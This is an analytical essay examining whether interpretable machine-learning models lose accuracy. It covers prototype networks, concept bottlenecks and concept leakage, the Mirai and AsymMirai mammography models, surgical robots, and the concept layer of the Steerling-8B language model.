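In the strictest sense, a model is interpretable if a person can work through all of it from input to output. Under Rudin's 2025 test, a model is simple if it fits on an index card or a piece of paper. Optimized decision trees and additive models can pass this test, as can points scores.

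In a weaker sense, a model is interpretable if people can read its last step. A network computes features that nobody can read, but people can follow how those features produce the prediction. The slides show a bird classifier that works this way. It compares parts of a photograph with typical parts of each species and adds up points for the matches, 2 for one, 1 for another and half a point for a third, and the total favors a clay-colored sparrow. The sum is as easy to follow as the RiskSLIM score for released prisoners, but a deep network still computes how alike two patches of feathers look. Grote calls the interpretability of such designs "moderate" and that of regressions and trees "strong", and doubts that the strong kind can replace the best networks on medical images.

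The remaining meaning of interpretability is guaranteed answers, where a method answers certain specified questions about an output either exactly or with a known error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) similarly treats an explanation as a simpler model built to answer chosen questions about cause and effect inside a larger system. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) ranks models by how much computation it takes to answer such questions.

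BagNet, an image classifier that Grote discusses, shows how much these meanings differ. It scores small patches of an image and combines the scores linearly, so we can calculate exactly how much each patch added to the score for *dog*. On ImageNet, the best-known image benchmark, BagNet came close to the best deep networks of its time. If a later version matched the best networks, it would guarantee exact answers about each patch's contribution with no loss of accuracy. But a deep network would still produce the score for each patch, and nobody could work through that network's calculations. We would still not know how much accuracy a fully readable model would lose.

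Some questions have guaranteed answers for every model, readable or not. For example, a user can find out whether an output would change without a particular word by deleting the word and running the model again, provided the model always gives the same output for the same input. Even full readability doesn't make every answer easy to compute. *Additive Models Explained* proves that several common questions about additive models belong to a harder class of problem when the inputs are continuous than when all their values can be listed, although a person can read the models' curves in both cases.

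CORELS minimizes a formula that includes a penalty for the number of rules. Rudin, Chen and colleagues generalize this formula so that the designer can choose a different penalty and add hard constraints, depending on the field. For photographs, the constraint may be that the model reasons by comparison with earlier cases. Rudin and her colleagues say that the definition of interpretability changes for raw data, and that interpretable neural networks suffice for images without a loss of accuracy.

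On tabular data, "no trade-off" therefore means that a fully readable model loses no accuracy, while on images it means that a model with a readable last step loses none. Success with one is little evidence for the other. Rudin, Chen and colleagues defend the flexible definition of interpretability by pointing out that accuracy also has many measures and nobody insists on a single one. That is fair, but researchers who compare accuracy normally state which measure they used, and those who claim that interpretability does not reduce accuracy should likewise state which kind of interpretability they mean. Rudin, Chen and colleagues also concede that accuracy almost always trades off against *sparsity*, particularly in extremely small models.

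A designer can also make a model interpretable for only some inputs. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) studies hybrids in which a tree handles the simple cases and passes the complicated ones to a black box. Passing on more cases makes the hybrid more accurate but less interpretable, so the designer can choose how much interpretability to give up for accuracy.

### The robotic surgeon

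People debating black boxes often pose a hypothetical choice between an accurate but opaque robotic surgeon and a less accurate human one. Rudin, Chen and colleagues reply that the choice is moot once someone builds an interpretable robotic surgeon. They say there is no reason to believe that such a robot would be worse than a black-box one, because interpretable models can solve even the most difficult computer vision benchmarks. In their terms, the question is whether the Rashomon set contains an interpretable robot, and they hold that all the scientific evidence so far suggests it would.

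The objection that the surgeon hypothetical assumes its conclusion is right, since nothing in the hypothetical shows that the accurate surgeon has to be opaque. The step from image benchmarks to surgery is much weaker, because benchmarks test labeling, while a surgeon has to act on tissue that moves in response.

Surgical robots that learn from demonstrations now allow a partial test. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, recorded a surgeon's hand-held instruments during operations on four live rabbits and trained a neural network on 849 of these demonstrations. The network then controlled two robot arms that removed the appendix in three of four other rabbits, while a surgeon told the system which phase of the operation it was in. To choose the design, they had compared 31 candidates by having them operate in a simulator. Candidates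 whose predicted movements were closer to the recorded ones tended to be *less* safe when they acted. If results on fixed recordings of the same operation can mislead this badly, a tie between an interpretable model and a black box at labeling photographs is very weak evidence of a tie in surgery. A black box's lead on an image benchmark would likewise not show that it makes the better surgeon.

The appeal to the Rashomon set is doubtful too. It conflicts with Rudin's 2025 view that the Rashomon effect may be weaker in non-noisy problems, which Rudin says include vision. It also does poorly on a quick test recommended by Semenova, Rudin and Parr, running several kinds of algorithm to see whether they perform about equally well. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested four kinds of model on a robot that follows a surgeon's suturing, grabbing, pulling and releasing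 the thread at every stitch. Their success rates under ideal conditions ranged from 50% to 75%, whereas seven kinds of model differed by about four points on the FICO loan data. One robotics experiment can't establish that the Rashomon set is small, but it gives no sign of a large one.

Yee and colleagues also found that replacing a standard image network with one pretrained on other images cut unsafe behavior by about a factor of ten. Much of the safety therefore came from learned features, which people cannot read. This counts against a fully readable surgeon, but one with a readable last step could keep the same features.

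Their robot already has some readable parts. One is the phase of the operation, a named variable with four values. When the network that estimated the phase failed with the camera used on live animals, the surgeon could enter it by pressing a key. The cutting current also switches on only if five conditions hold, including a closed jaw on the cutting instrument and an operator's interlock. This guarantees that the software cannot get current while the jaw reads as open, even though nobody can follow how the network chooses its movements. No one has yet compared an interpretable surgical robot with an opaque one on the same operation, so the claim that the interpretable one need be no worse remains a conjecture.

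### Language models and the black boxes Rudin accepts

Rudin still defends the general claim. According to INFORMS, Rudin argued in a keynote at its 2026 analytics conference that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often simply wrong. Rudin does not make this claim about language models. In AIhub's interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), Rudin said that "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable", because nobody knows what interpretability means for them. In another interview, Gulan's *Opening the Black Box*, Rudin said that researchers know how to interpret models of images and time series, but compared a system like ChatGPT to a smoothie in which one can no longer tell where any ingredient went.

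Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, define interpretability as extracting relevant knowledge from a model about relationships in the data or ones the model has learned. What counts as relevant depends on the problem and the audience. Under this definition, a user could ask the model itself why it rejected an answer, though Singh, Inala and colleagues acknowledge that the reply may be baseless. Rudin, Barnett and colleagues set a stricter standard in their slides, rejecting plausible explanations that carry no guarantee of truth. Until the two sides agree on what a language model would have to provide, no one can test the general claim that such models can be interpretable without losing accuracy.

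Rudin does accept black boxes in several situations:

- Mistakes matter little, as in advertising or labeling photographs of dogs.
- A person can check or correct the output afterwards, as when software outlines the organs in a medical image.
- The model is completely reliable and the explanation would be trivial, as in "there is no lesion in this mammogram".
- There is no practical way to build an interpretable model, an exception that Rudin, Zhong and colleagues allow.

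Rudin, Chen and colleagues say that opacity would be a problem even in a very reliable self-driving car, because if its vision system caused a crash, nobody could explain why.

The last exception on the list, read literally, could cover every current language model, including one that advises a judge. The exception for checkable output is more useful because it distinguishes between uses of a model. A radiologist can see at a glance whether an outline follows the edge of the heart, but checking a legal memorandum with forty citations may take hours. Once an agent has sent a payment or deleted a file, a correction may come too late.

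## Can image models be interpretable without losing accuracy?

Researchers have mainly tried two ways to make image networks interpretable. A prototype network compares parts of an image with parts of training images and adds up the matches. A concept bottleneck first predicts concepts that people have named, such as "bone spur", and then bases its answer on those predictions alone. Both designs leave the early layers opaque, so neither is interpretable in the strictest sense. At best, people can read the last step and get guaranteed answers to certain questions.

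### Prototype networks

ProtoPNet is the design behind the bird classifier in Rudin's slides. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, a team that included Rudin, trained it to recognize 200 species. One of their examples is a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, which the model classifies in four steps:

1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describe that part of the picture.
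2. The model compares every cell z with every prototype p, a list of the same length taken from a training photograph. There are ten prototypes for each species, or 2,000 in all.
3. For each prototype, only the best-matching cell counts. The similarity score is

$$s(p) = \max_{z}\; \log\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+\varepsilon}$$

   where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. The woodpecker's head scores 6.499 against a prototypical head of its species, and its wing scores 4.392 against a prototypical wing.
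4. The score for each species is a weighted sum of the similarities, and the species with the highest total wins. With weights of 1, the value at which training starts, the head and the wing contribute 10.891 points to "red-bellied woodpecker".

Training rewards correct classification and also pulls each photograph towards a prototype of its own species and away from the prototypes of other species. The algorithm then replaces every prototype with the closest patch from a real training photograph of that species, so each prototype can be shown as a picture. People can see exactly how many points each match added, but not how the network determines that two patches are alike.

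Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNets on six standard networks and compared each with the unmodified network, using photographs cropped to the bird.

| Base network | Unmodified | ProtoPNet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | −0.3 |
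| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | −2.1 |

Adding prototypes raised the accuracy of the two weakest networks and lowered that of the four stronger ones. The best single ProtoPNet was 2.1 points less accurate than the best single ordinary network (80.2% against 82.3%). Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the 85.1% of a leading opaque model. But the combined model has 30 prototypes per species for a person to look at, and combining three ordinary networks would probably improve their accuracy too. On uncropped photographs, a combination of three ProtoPNets reached 80.8%, while the best other deep network in the comparison reached 86.5%.

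### Do the matches make sense to people?

"This looks like that" is a useful explanation only if the patches the network scores as similar are the same ones that look similar to a person. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that a network can score patches as similar when they look different to a person, and as different when they look similar.

In one experiment, researchers altered part of a bird photograph by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, a change people cannot see. A prototype of a bird's head then matched the bird's stomach, with a higher score than it had for the real head. The network still named the right species, but its explanation had become absurd.

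In the other experiment, they compressed the photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEGs before training. When they gave the trained network an uncompressed photograph of one of those species, the similarity scores dropped sharply, although the two versions look nearly the same to a person. The network had learned to use compression marks to identify the species. Its explanation still pointed to a part of the bird, so a reader would not have known that compression affected the scores.

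The first experiment needs someone trying to fool the model, but the second could happen by accident in any hospital that collects images from several machines. It would also be harder to notice there, because a wrong match between two patches of tissue is less obvious than a head matched to a stomach. Hoffmann and colleagues do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They found that standard countermeasures, such as training on altered images, made ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate. The accuracy table above therefore understates how much accuracy is lost when people need explanations they can rely on.

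Researchers have since tried to make the matches clearer. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a separate method to explain ProtoPNet's prototypes, which brings back the after-the-fact explanation that the design was supposed to replace. In *This Looks Like Those* (2023), Ma, Zhao, Rudin and colleagues changed the model itself so that each prototype corresponds to several image patches. If all the patches are the same shade of blue, the reader can see that the match depends on color. Ma and colleagues report comparable accuracy. Several examples make a prototype's meaning easier to guess, but they would not expose compression marks that all the examples share.

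*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can use these explanations, in 19 online studies with 50 participants each. In the main task, participants saw a photograph of a bird and four possible predictions, each with its explanation but without the species name, and had to pick the correct one. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants were right 54.5% of the time with explanations from ProtoPNet and 33.8% with those from ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. With heat maps added afterwards to an ordinary network, they were right 71.2% of the time, so building the explanation into the model gave no visible advantage. All these figures are for photographs that the models had classified correctly.

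More worryingly, participants who saw one ProtoPNet prediction at a time believed 53.6% of the incorrect ones, compared with 73.2% of the correct ones. Exposing mistakes is much of the reason for having explanations in high-stakes work. Participants' ratings of the similarity between patches had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues found no significant relationship, though that comparison appears to rest on very few data points.

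People also had trouble telling what BagNet had predicted, even though it always predicts the class with the strongest heat map. When participants had to choose which of four classes it had predicted, they were right 50.4% of the time on birds it had classified correctly and 30.0% of the time on birds it had misclassified.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that HIVE's questions are flawed for prototype models because they ask people to grade vague qualities on a fine scale and leave out the similarity scores that the model uses. The second objection is a good one, since participants judged the evidence without knowing how much weight the model gave it. But Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because ProtoTree has 511 decision nodes, and people in pilot studies found it overwhelming. The participants were also not bird experts, and a radiologist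 looking at X-rays might do better.

Participants still wanted the explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2% more accurate in a low-risk setting and 10.9% more accurate in a high-risk one. But they often believed wrong predictions because of the explanations, so their preference is poor evidence that the explanations are worth that much accuracy.

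### Concept bottlenecks

A prototype has no name, and the reader has to guess what it stands for. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid this by choosing the concepts in advance. Their model has two stages:

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

The network g turns an image x into a short list of concept values, and f turns those values into the answer ŷ. Each training image needs labels for the concepts c as well as for the answer y. One loss, L<sub>Y</sub>, penalizes wrong answers and another, L<sub>C</sub>, penalizes wrong concepts. The *joint* version of the model minimizes

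$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\,y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C}\big(g_j(x_i),\,c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

where i runs over the images, j runs over the concepts, and λ sets how much the concepts matter. In the *independent* version, g learns to predict concepts and f separately learns to predict answers from the true concepts. A *sequential* version trains g first and then fits f to its predictions.

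Koh and colleagues tested the design on grading arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. They also tested it on identifying the species in 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing color.

| Model | Knee grade, typical error (scale of 0 to 3) | Bird species, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
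| Opaque network also trained on the concept labels | 0.425 | 16.2% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |

On knees, the bottleneck doesn't reduce accuracy and may increase it. It also needed only about a quarter of the data to match the unmodified network. Knees are a favorable case because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade, so once g has found the concepts, little else in the image can affect the grade. On birds, the best bottleneck is 2.4 points less accurate than the unmodified network and 3.7 points less accurate than the opaque network that had the same concept labels, which is the fairer comparison.

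The main attraction is that a person can correct the model. If it mistakes a flaw in the image for a bone spur and predicts severe arthritis, a radiologist who notices can set that concept to zero. Then f recalculates the grade with the other nine concepts unchanged. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded true values. Correcting two concepts per knee cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologists took part, and the simulation on birds assumed that experts never make mistakes.

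In the bird results, correcting concepts improved the independent bottleneck but not the joint one, which was the most accurate. The joint model's failure to improve may be partly technical, since Koh and colleagues had to choose somewhat arbitrary values to insert. A modified joint model responded better to corrections, but its error rate before any correction rose to 22.4%. A bird model that people can usefully correct therefore loses about 5 to 6.5 points of accuracy, compared with 2.4 for one that only displays its concepts.

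Bottlenecks did have an advantage when the backgrounds of the images changed. In another experiment, each species appeared against one kind of background in training and a different kind in testing. The unmodified network was wrong 62.7% of the time and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Koh and colleagues point out that the advantage depends on the concepts and on the change, but here a benchmark with the original backgrounds would have favored the unmodified network, even though it did worse on the new ones.

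The last step, f, is also easier to read in some models than in others. In the bird model, f is a weighted sum of the attributes. In the knee model, it is a small three-layer network. Nobody can read that network at a glance, but anyone can change a concept and see exactly how the grade changes.

### Concept leakage

A concept value can carry more information than its name suggests. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They took handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a network on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They then used a second network to predict from these two values whether a digit was odd or even. Since the true answer to both concepts was always no, the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

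This happened because the concepts were probabilities rather than yes/no answers. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it might get a 0.02 probability of being a 4, where the 0 gets 0.0001. Both mean "not a four", but the second network can use the difference to infer something about the digit's shape, an effect called concept leakage.

Another of their experiments shows how leakage can inflate accuracy. The right answer was "yes" when at least two of three independent conditions held, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. A model given only those two conditions can reach an AUC of at most 0.875. The bottleneck model reached 0.999 because joint training had encoded information about the missing condition in the values for the other two. A doctor who read those values as "condition one" and "condition two" would misunderstand why the model gave its answer.

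Leakage may also explain a result from Koh and colleagues. When they trained the knee model with little weight on the concepts (λ = 0.01), replacing its predicted concept values with the true ones slightly increased its error. The second stage apparently relied on information in the predicted values besides the concepts. Some of the four points by which the joint bird model beats the independent one could also come from leakage.

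Mahinpei and colleagues tried training the concepts before the main task, adding unnamed values to absorb the extra information, and forcing the concept values to be uncorrelated, but none of these eliminated leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) rounds each concept to yes or no, and in its artificial tests accuracy fell to about 50% when the concepts were irrelevant, as it should. Rounding does not fully solve the problem, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts can together describe an image surprisingly well.

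*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls leakage the most fundamental drawback of models trained on named concepts. It describes one remedy, which gives the model a direct path from the image to the answer, alongside the concepts. The concepts are then less likely to carry hidden information, but the answer no longer depends on them alone, and correcting one has a less predictable effect. Some researchers see leakage more favorably, as the title of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) indicates. Mahinpei and colleagues themselves regard it as a useful warning that the list of concepts is probably incomplete if probabilities predict the answer much better than yes/no labels do.

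When a concept bottleneck model is as accurate as a black box, the result is therefore hard to interpret without a test for leakage, meaning information in the concepts beyond what their names describe. If the bottleneck model becomes less accurate than the black box once the leakage is removed, the original model was only partly interpretable.

### Larger datasets

Classifying images of birds or knees is a narrow task. ImageNet requires a model to distinguish 1,000 kinds of object, and early prototype networks did poorly on it. Recent designs attach an interpretable part to the output of a large pretrained network and leave the network itself unchanged.

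*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) adds a dictionary of prototypes shared by all classes. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) describes each image with at most 16 visual concepts from a dictionary of 1,024 and assigns every location in the image to exactly one of them. The paper also lists the scores of DN-CBM and CFM, two concept models built on CLIP, a network trained on images and text.

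| Interpretable model | Base network | Base network alone | Interpretable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoQuant | ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 77.9% |
| ProtoQuant | ViT-B/16 | 80.7% | 80.1% |
| ProtoQuant | ConvNeXt-Large | 84.1% | 82.9% |
| DN-CBM | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 80.2% | 79.5% |
| CFM | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 80.2% | 78.9% |
| DisParQ | DINOv2-B/14 | 83.4% | 83.2% |

The losses range from 0.2 to 3 points, a clear improvement. InfoDisent, an earlier prototype method, lost 13 points on ResNet-50 and, according to *AtomEx* (2026), about 2 on ViT-B/16. Results on birds have also improved. ProtoQuant reached 87.6%, compared with 88.4% for its base network alone, and DisParQ reached 89.4%, compared with 90.4% for its base network.

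These comparisons hold the base network fixed, so they measure the accuracy lost by adding the interpretable part, not the larger gap between interpretable models and the best opaque model. ConvNeXt-Large on its own beats every interpretable model in the table, and much bigger opaque networks had passed 90% on ImageNet by 2022. Size and training data account for much of their lead. An interpretable version of one of them might lose as little accuracy as DisParQ did, but neither study tried it. The quality of the baseline also matters. *DINO-QPM* (2026) reports that its interpretable model was more accurate than its opaque baselines on both datasets, but also that one of those baselines scored lower than in its original publication.

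How small the losses are also depends on how much a person would have to read. On birds, the full version of ProtoQuant reached its headline accuracy of 87.8%. Limiting each species to its ten most important prototypes, far fewer than in the full version, reduced accuracy to 67.2%. Further training brought it back to 86.1%, which is still a good result but about 1.7 points below the full version.

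DisParQ comes closest to a tie in accuracy, but it is the hardest of these models to read. Besides its 16 concepts, it records a code for how each one looks, such as the type of a wheel. Removing these codes lowered accuracy by 12.2 points in the researchers' tests, which means much of the accuracy depends on details that have no name. Another neural network then combines the concepts and codes before the final classification, so even the last step is not readable in the way ProtoPNet's is. The model guarantees an answer to only one kind of question, which is how the prediction changes when someone deletes a concept.

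DisParQ's concepts seem clearer than those of older methods. In a study, 120 participants saw examples of a concept and then had to choose which of four regions in a new image contained it. They chose correctly 69% of the time with DisParQ, compared with 60% for an older prototype method and 53% for CFM. Guessing would give 25%. But recognizing a concept is easier than spotting a wrong prediction, which the HIVE participants had trouble doing.

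### Mammography

In breast cancer screening, where the stakes are high, researchers have compared an interpretable model with a leading black box on the same patients. The black box, Mirai, is a neural network that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years from her screening mammograms. A good estimate could help doctors decide who needs more frequent screening. But *Are better AI algorithms for breast cancer detection also better at predicting* notes that it is not clear why Mirai appears to perform well.

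In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), another team that included Rudin, replaced the images of one breast with mirror images of the other, so that the two sides matched perfectly. Mirai then consistently predicted low risk, even for women with lesions that needed attention. It evidently relied largely on differences between the left and right breast.

They built a simpler model, AsymMirai, on that idea. Mirai passes four standard X-ray views through an image network and feeds the resulting features to a transformer, a second complex network that produces the risk estimates. AsymMirai keeps the image network and drops the transformer. It subtracts the features of one breast from those of the other at each location, finds the small window where the difference is greatest, and averages the results for the two viewing angles. The output is one risk score and a box on the mammogram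 showing where the score came from.

This makes the last step readable, so a reader can always tell which tissue produced the score. The image network that computes how different two patches of tissue are remains as opaque as in Mirai. AsymMirai is also not a faithful explanation of Mirai, because the correlation between their scores is about 0.7, which means each accounts for only about half of the variation in the other.

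The table gives both models' AUC on screening mammograms from Emory University's collection.

| Horizon | Patients | Mirai | AsymMirai | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16,314 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 2 years | 10,523 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| 3 years | 8,408 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 4 years | 6,807 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| 5 years | 5,419 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.05 |

Donnelly and colleagues describe the two models' performance as similar and note that the confidence intervals overlap. But both models scored the same women, and a direct test found the small difference significant at every horizon (p = 0.002 for one year and below 0.001 for the others). An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so at five years AsymMirai loses about a quarter of Mirai's advantage over chance (5 of 21 points). The one-year figures deserve less weight, because some of those cancers may already have been present at the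 time of the mammogram.

Whether a loss of 0.05 matters clinically depends on the alternative. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* describes a comparison in which Mirai had a five-year AUC of 0.67 and Tyrer-Cuzick, a standard model based on questions about a woman's history, had 0.61. A loss of 0.05 would cancel most of that gain. *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Imaging Biomarker Based on Mammography for Breast Cancer Risk Prediction* found a much wider gap. Its own opaque model, which performed about as well as Mirai, had a five-year AUC of 0.81, against 0.57 for Tyrer-Cuzick. The same loss would cancel only about a fifth of that gain. Neither comparison included AsymMirai. The difference could well be clinically important, so a hospital should not treat Mirai and AsymMirai as interchangeable just because they have been described as "similar".

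The loss also varies between groups of patients. For African American patients it was 0.09 at one year and 0.07 at five years, compared with 0.05 and 0.04 for White patients. For women under 50, the five-year loss was 0.01, which could easily be due to chance.

In return, the box lets a radiologist recognize some bad predictions. AsymMirai gave one woman a high risk score because her breast was badly positioned in the image, and another a moderate score because one view left out an implant. A radiologist could see the cause and discount both scores. Mirai also gave the first woman a high score, but with no indication of why. If radiologists using AsymMirai caught enough such errors, they might outperform Mirai, but testing this would require a study with radiologists.

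The location of the box may also show when to trust the model. Among 183 women for whom AsymMirai highlighted nearly the same tissue in successive screenings, its three-year AUC was 0.92. This result is promising but fragile, because the 183 come from a group of 549 such women, only five of whom developed cancer. The researchers also chose their definition of "nearly the same" after seeing how it affected performance.

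Differences between hospitals can be much larger than 0.05. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* reports that Mirai's concordance index, a measure similar to AUC that covers the whole follow-up period, was between 0.76 and 0.81 in the United States, Sweden and Taiwan. In *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk*, a study of Mexican women, it was 0.63 overall and 0.55 on one manufacturer's machines, though the 0.55 estimate is very uncertain. A model that shows where its score comes from could help a hospital investigate such a drop. But AsymMirai reuses Mirai's image network and may fail on the same machines, and Donnelly and colleagues have so far tested it only on Emory's data.

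## Can language models be built to be interpretable at no cost?

A concept bottleneck for bird photographs can manage with 112 attributes because the model only has to name a species. A language model has to write about anything, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it chooses each token from as many as 100,000 candidates. Two recent projects try to make language models readable. The company Guide Labs built Steerling-8B so that people can read the last step before the output. OpenAI built weight-sparse transformers to try to make the whole computation readable, at least for small tasks.

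Making a language model interpretable can worsen its predictions for the same amount of training computation (compute), or increase the compute needed for equally good predictions.

### Earlier designs

In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) sort designs for intrinsically interpretable language models into five families. They write that transparency and scalability "need not be mutually exclusive", but they name a drawback for each family.

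| Family | What makes the model readable | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency | Each operation has a clear mathematical meaning | Less expressive, less efficient to train |
| Concept alignment | Internal variables match human concepts | An "alignment tax" on capacity, or extra labeling |
| Representational decomposability | Separate parts of the internal state carry separate factors | Hard to enforce without much supervision or lost flexibility |
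| Explicit modularization | A router sends each input to specialized modules | Routing complicates training |
| Latent sparsity | Training switches off most connections or activity | Harder to train, possibly less expressive |

Steerling-8B belongs mainly to the second family, and weight-sparse transformers belong to the fifth.

Steerling had several predecessors. A strict concept bottleneck discards whatever its concepts miss, which is a lot on open-ended text. CB-LLM, a concept-bottleneck language model from 2025, therefore keeps an unlabeled path beside the concepts, and its training penalizes concept-related information in that path. Codebook Features (2024) needs no labels and forces each internal state to be a combination of a few entries from a learned codebook, but its developers tested it only on fairly small models and a limited set of tasks. Backpack language models (2023) give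 every word several fixed "sense vectors" and predict the next word from a weighted sum of them. Gao, Meng and colleagues say that designs with an unlabeled path "trade partial structural fidelity for enhanced capability", a trade Steerling also makes, with far more concepts.

### The concept layer in Steerling-8B

Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, in February 2026. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) later published the technical account in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

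To build a list of concepts, the team used an existing language model to tag 44 million passages of text, then merged the tags into 33,732 named concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing". A smaller model then labeled the whole training text, about 1.5 trillion tokens, passage by passage. To check the names, the team showed people the words most typical of a concept and asked them to rate how well various names fitted, from 1 to 5. Names from the list scored 3.98, names written by other people scored 3.50, and similar but wrong names scored 2.72.

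The layer sits at the very end of the network. At that point an ordinary language model has reduced everything it has computed about a position in the text to a list of numbers h (4,096 of them in Steerling). It multiplies h by a set of weights W<sub>y</sub> to get a score for each possible token y, and a higher score makes the token more likely. Steerling writes h as a sum of three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

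Here k̂ adds up the contributions of the named concepts, û does the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learned without labels, and ε is whatever remains. Because the score is a weighted sum, it splits in the same way:

$$\text{score}(y) = \hat{k}\cdot W_y + \hat{u}\cdot W_y + \varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

Each of the first two terms is a sum of one number per concept. Suppose the token "ballot" has a score of 8.0. A concept for elections contributes 2.5, the other named concepts −0.5, the unnamed concepts 5.0 and the remainder 1.0. Deleting the elections concept while holding the other parts fixed lowers the score to exactly 5.5. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any one score.

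In the bottleneck of Koh and colleagues, the answer depends on named concepts alone. Steerling also keeps a remainder, which is everything the concepts leave over, so the three parts always add up to the original h and the output step receives the same numbers as it would without the split. The constraint comes from training, which rewards the model for detecting the labeled concepts, trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce what the named ones miss, penalizes overlap between the two groups, and randomly drops the remainder so that the model relies on it less. Because this design restricts the model only loosely, it should lose little accuracy.

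### What the layer costs

To measure the cost, Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of model with and without the layer. One kind writes from left to right, as most language models do. The other is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in masked tokens and can do so in any order within a block. Steerling is of this second kind. The models ranged from 9 million to 5.7 billion parameters, not counting the layer. At each of four compute budgets, the team trained several sizes and estimated the lowest loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. They then fitted a curve

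$$L(C) = a\,C^{\alpha}$$

where C is compute. The more negative α is, the faster the loss falls. A separate fit estimated a floor that no amount of compute would get below.

| Model | α | Fall in loss per tenfold compute | Fitted floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | 13% | 1.86 |
| Left-to-right with concept layer | −0.070 | 15% | 1.19 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 11% | 2.66 |
| Diffusion with concept layer | −0.072 | 15% | 1.94 |

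They conclude that the layer adds a small, fixed offset for each kind of model and is "not a scaling tax". The table only partly supports this, because it shows an offset in the exponents, and models with different exponents do not stay a fixed distance apart. Taken literally, the fits imply that the concept models improve faster and would eventually overtake the ordinary ones. The team doesn't believe this. The concept library is the same size in every model and makes up 89% of the smallest one, which wastes much of its capacity and has an unusually high loss. That makes the slope look steeper than it is. The floors are also very uncertain, with a 90% interval of about 0.1 to 2.5 for the diffusion model with the layer.

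These experiments give no sign that the layer reduces performance more as scale increases, but they don't pin down the size of the reduction. The results table lists exponents and floors but omits the gap in loss at equal compute. The range is also narrower than the "three orders of magnitude" in the paper's summary. The four matched budgets run from 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> to 3.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, a factor of about 50, and only two are identical for models with and without the layer.

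Steerling-8B itself took 7.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, about 250 times the largest matched run. The small concept models predicted that its loss would be 2.61, and it came out at 2.72, which means roughly 10% less probability on the correct token. That is a decent forecast over such a distance. But a forecast of one concept model from other concept models cannot reveal what the layer costs. For that, Guide Labs would have needed an 8-billion-parameter twin without the layer, trained on the same data, and the paper reports none. (The Steerling run occupied 320 processors for three weeks, so a twin would have been expensive.)

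The paper instead compares Steerling with other organizations' models of similar size. The base model is the version before training to follow instructions.

| Model | Base model, average of 7 benchmarks | Instruction-tuned, average of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
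| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

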